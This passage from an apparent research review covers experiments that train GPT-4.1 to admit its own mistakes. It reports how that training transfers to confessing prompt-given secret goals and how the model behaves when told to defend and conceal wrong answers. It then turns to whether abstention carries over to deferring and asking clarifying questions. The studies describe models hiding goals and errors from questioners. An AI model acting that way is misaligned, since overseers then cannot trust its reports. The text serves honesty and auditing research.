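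In an August 2026 post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid teaching GPT-4.1 to make mistakes by using mistakes it already makes. They asked it each question ten times and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. One version of the training used the model's own wrong answers, and the other used wrong answers it never gave. Both versions used the same questions and admissions.

| Source of the wrong answers | Errors on facts the original model answered correctly | Transfer to admitting secret goals |
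|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistakes | 11% | Much weaker |
| Supplied from outside | 48% | Nearly perfect when asked directly |

Li and colleagues' original model had a similar error rate, 43%. For GPT-4.1 without this training, the post gives an error rate of "essentially 0%" in the introduction and 9% in the results. If 9% is right, training on the model's own mistakes added only 2 percentage points. With either figure, supplying errors from outside raised the error rate far more, and according to the post, a model trained this way is suitable only for auditing.

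The model trained on its own errors was no more honest than the original model when pressured to hide a mistake. The researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to defend it and conceal any error, and then asked whether the answer was true. The score is how often the model admitted an error after wrong answers minus how often it did so after right ones. The model trained on outside errors scored 48 points, and the model trained on its own errors scored 5.

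How strongly the model believes its own mistakes doesn't seem to explain why training it to admit them gave lower results on secret goals than training on outside errors. This was the natural explanation, because a model that believes its mistakes would learn to contradict itself by admitting them. To test it, the researchers made two training sets of equal difficulty, one with wrong answers the model gave only occasionally (an average of 13% of the time) and one with wrong answers it gave often (65%). The results on secret goals were almost identical, and both were well below those for outside errors. Both versions also rejected 89% of wrong answers from elsewhere, so the model had not learned to reject only its own mistakes.

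Another possibility is that learning to state obvious falsehoods weakens a model's obedience to its instructions. Li and colleagues found that their model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request 61% of the time, down from 72%, and they traced the drop to training on false answers. The secret goals came with instructions to conceal them, so a less obedient model would reveal more. Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause, but they recommend tests in which honesty doesn't require disobedience.

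Both studies used one model, and Chaurasia and colleagues mostly trained each version only once. They can't inspect GPT-4.1's activations, and an answer the model never gives is also one it doesn't believe, so they can't fully separate not giving an answer from not believing it. The secret goals also came from the prompt, and a model that acquired a goal in training might not be able to describe it.

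### Whether one behavior brings the others

Learning to admit ignorance might also make a model better at asking clarifying questions, deferring or exploring safely. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on one of these four behaviors and measure the other three. None of the studies above does this, but some offer indirect evidence.

Kumaran and colleagues come closest to linking abstention with deferring. In their last experiment, a model that was less confident than a stated threshold was supposed to choose an option that meant asking an all-knowing system for help. The confidence that had predicted when models would abstain also predicted when they would ask for help. But in both cases the model chose option 5, and nobody had trained it on either behavior. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma almost never asked for help under the original prompt until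 the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find a better one.

The evidence on clarifying questions is less encouraging. If the context lacks a detail, the best response is often to ask for it. In such cases, supervised fine-tuning reduced abstention in AbstentionBench, and Luo and colleagues' rewritten examples helped little.

The four behaviors also need different information. A model that learns to estimate its chance of being right could use that estimate to decide when to abstain. It could also use it to decide when to defer if it knew how reliable the human was. To ask about other readings of a request, it would still need to recognize them, and a robot would need to recognize an unfamiliar ramp. Part of a skill can transfer without the rest, as when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model applied the escalation rule to a new subject but couldn't estimate its own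 accuracy.
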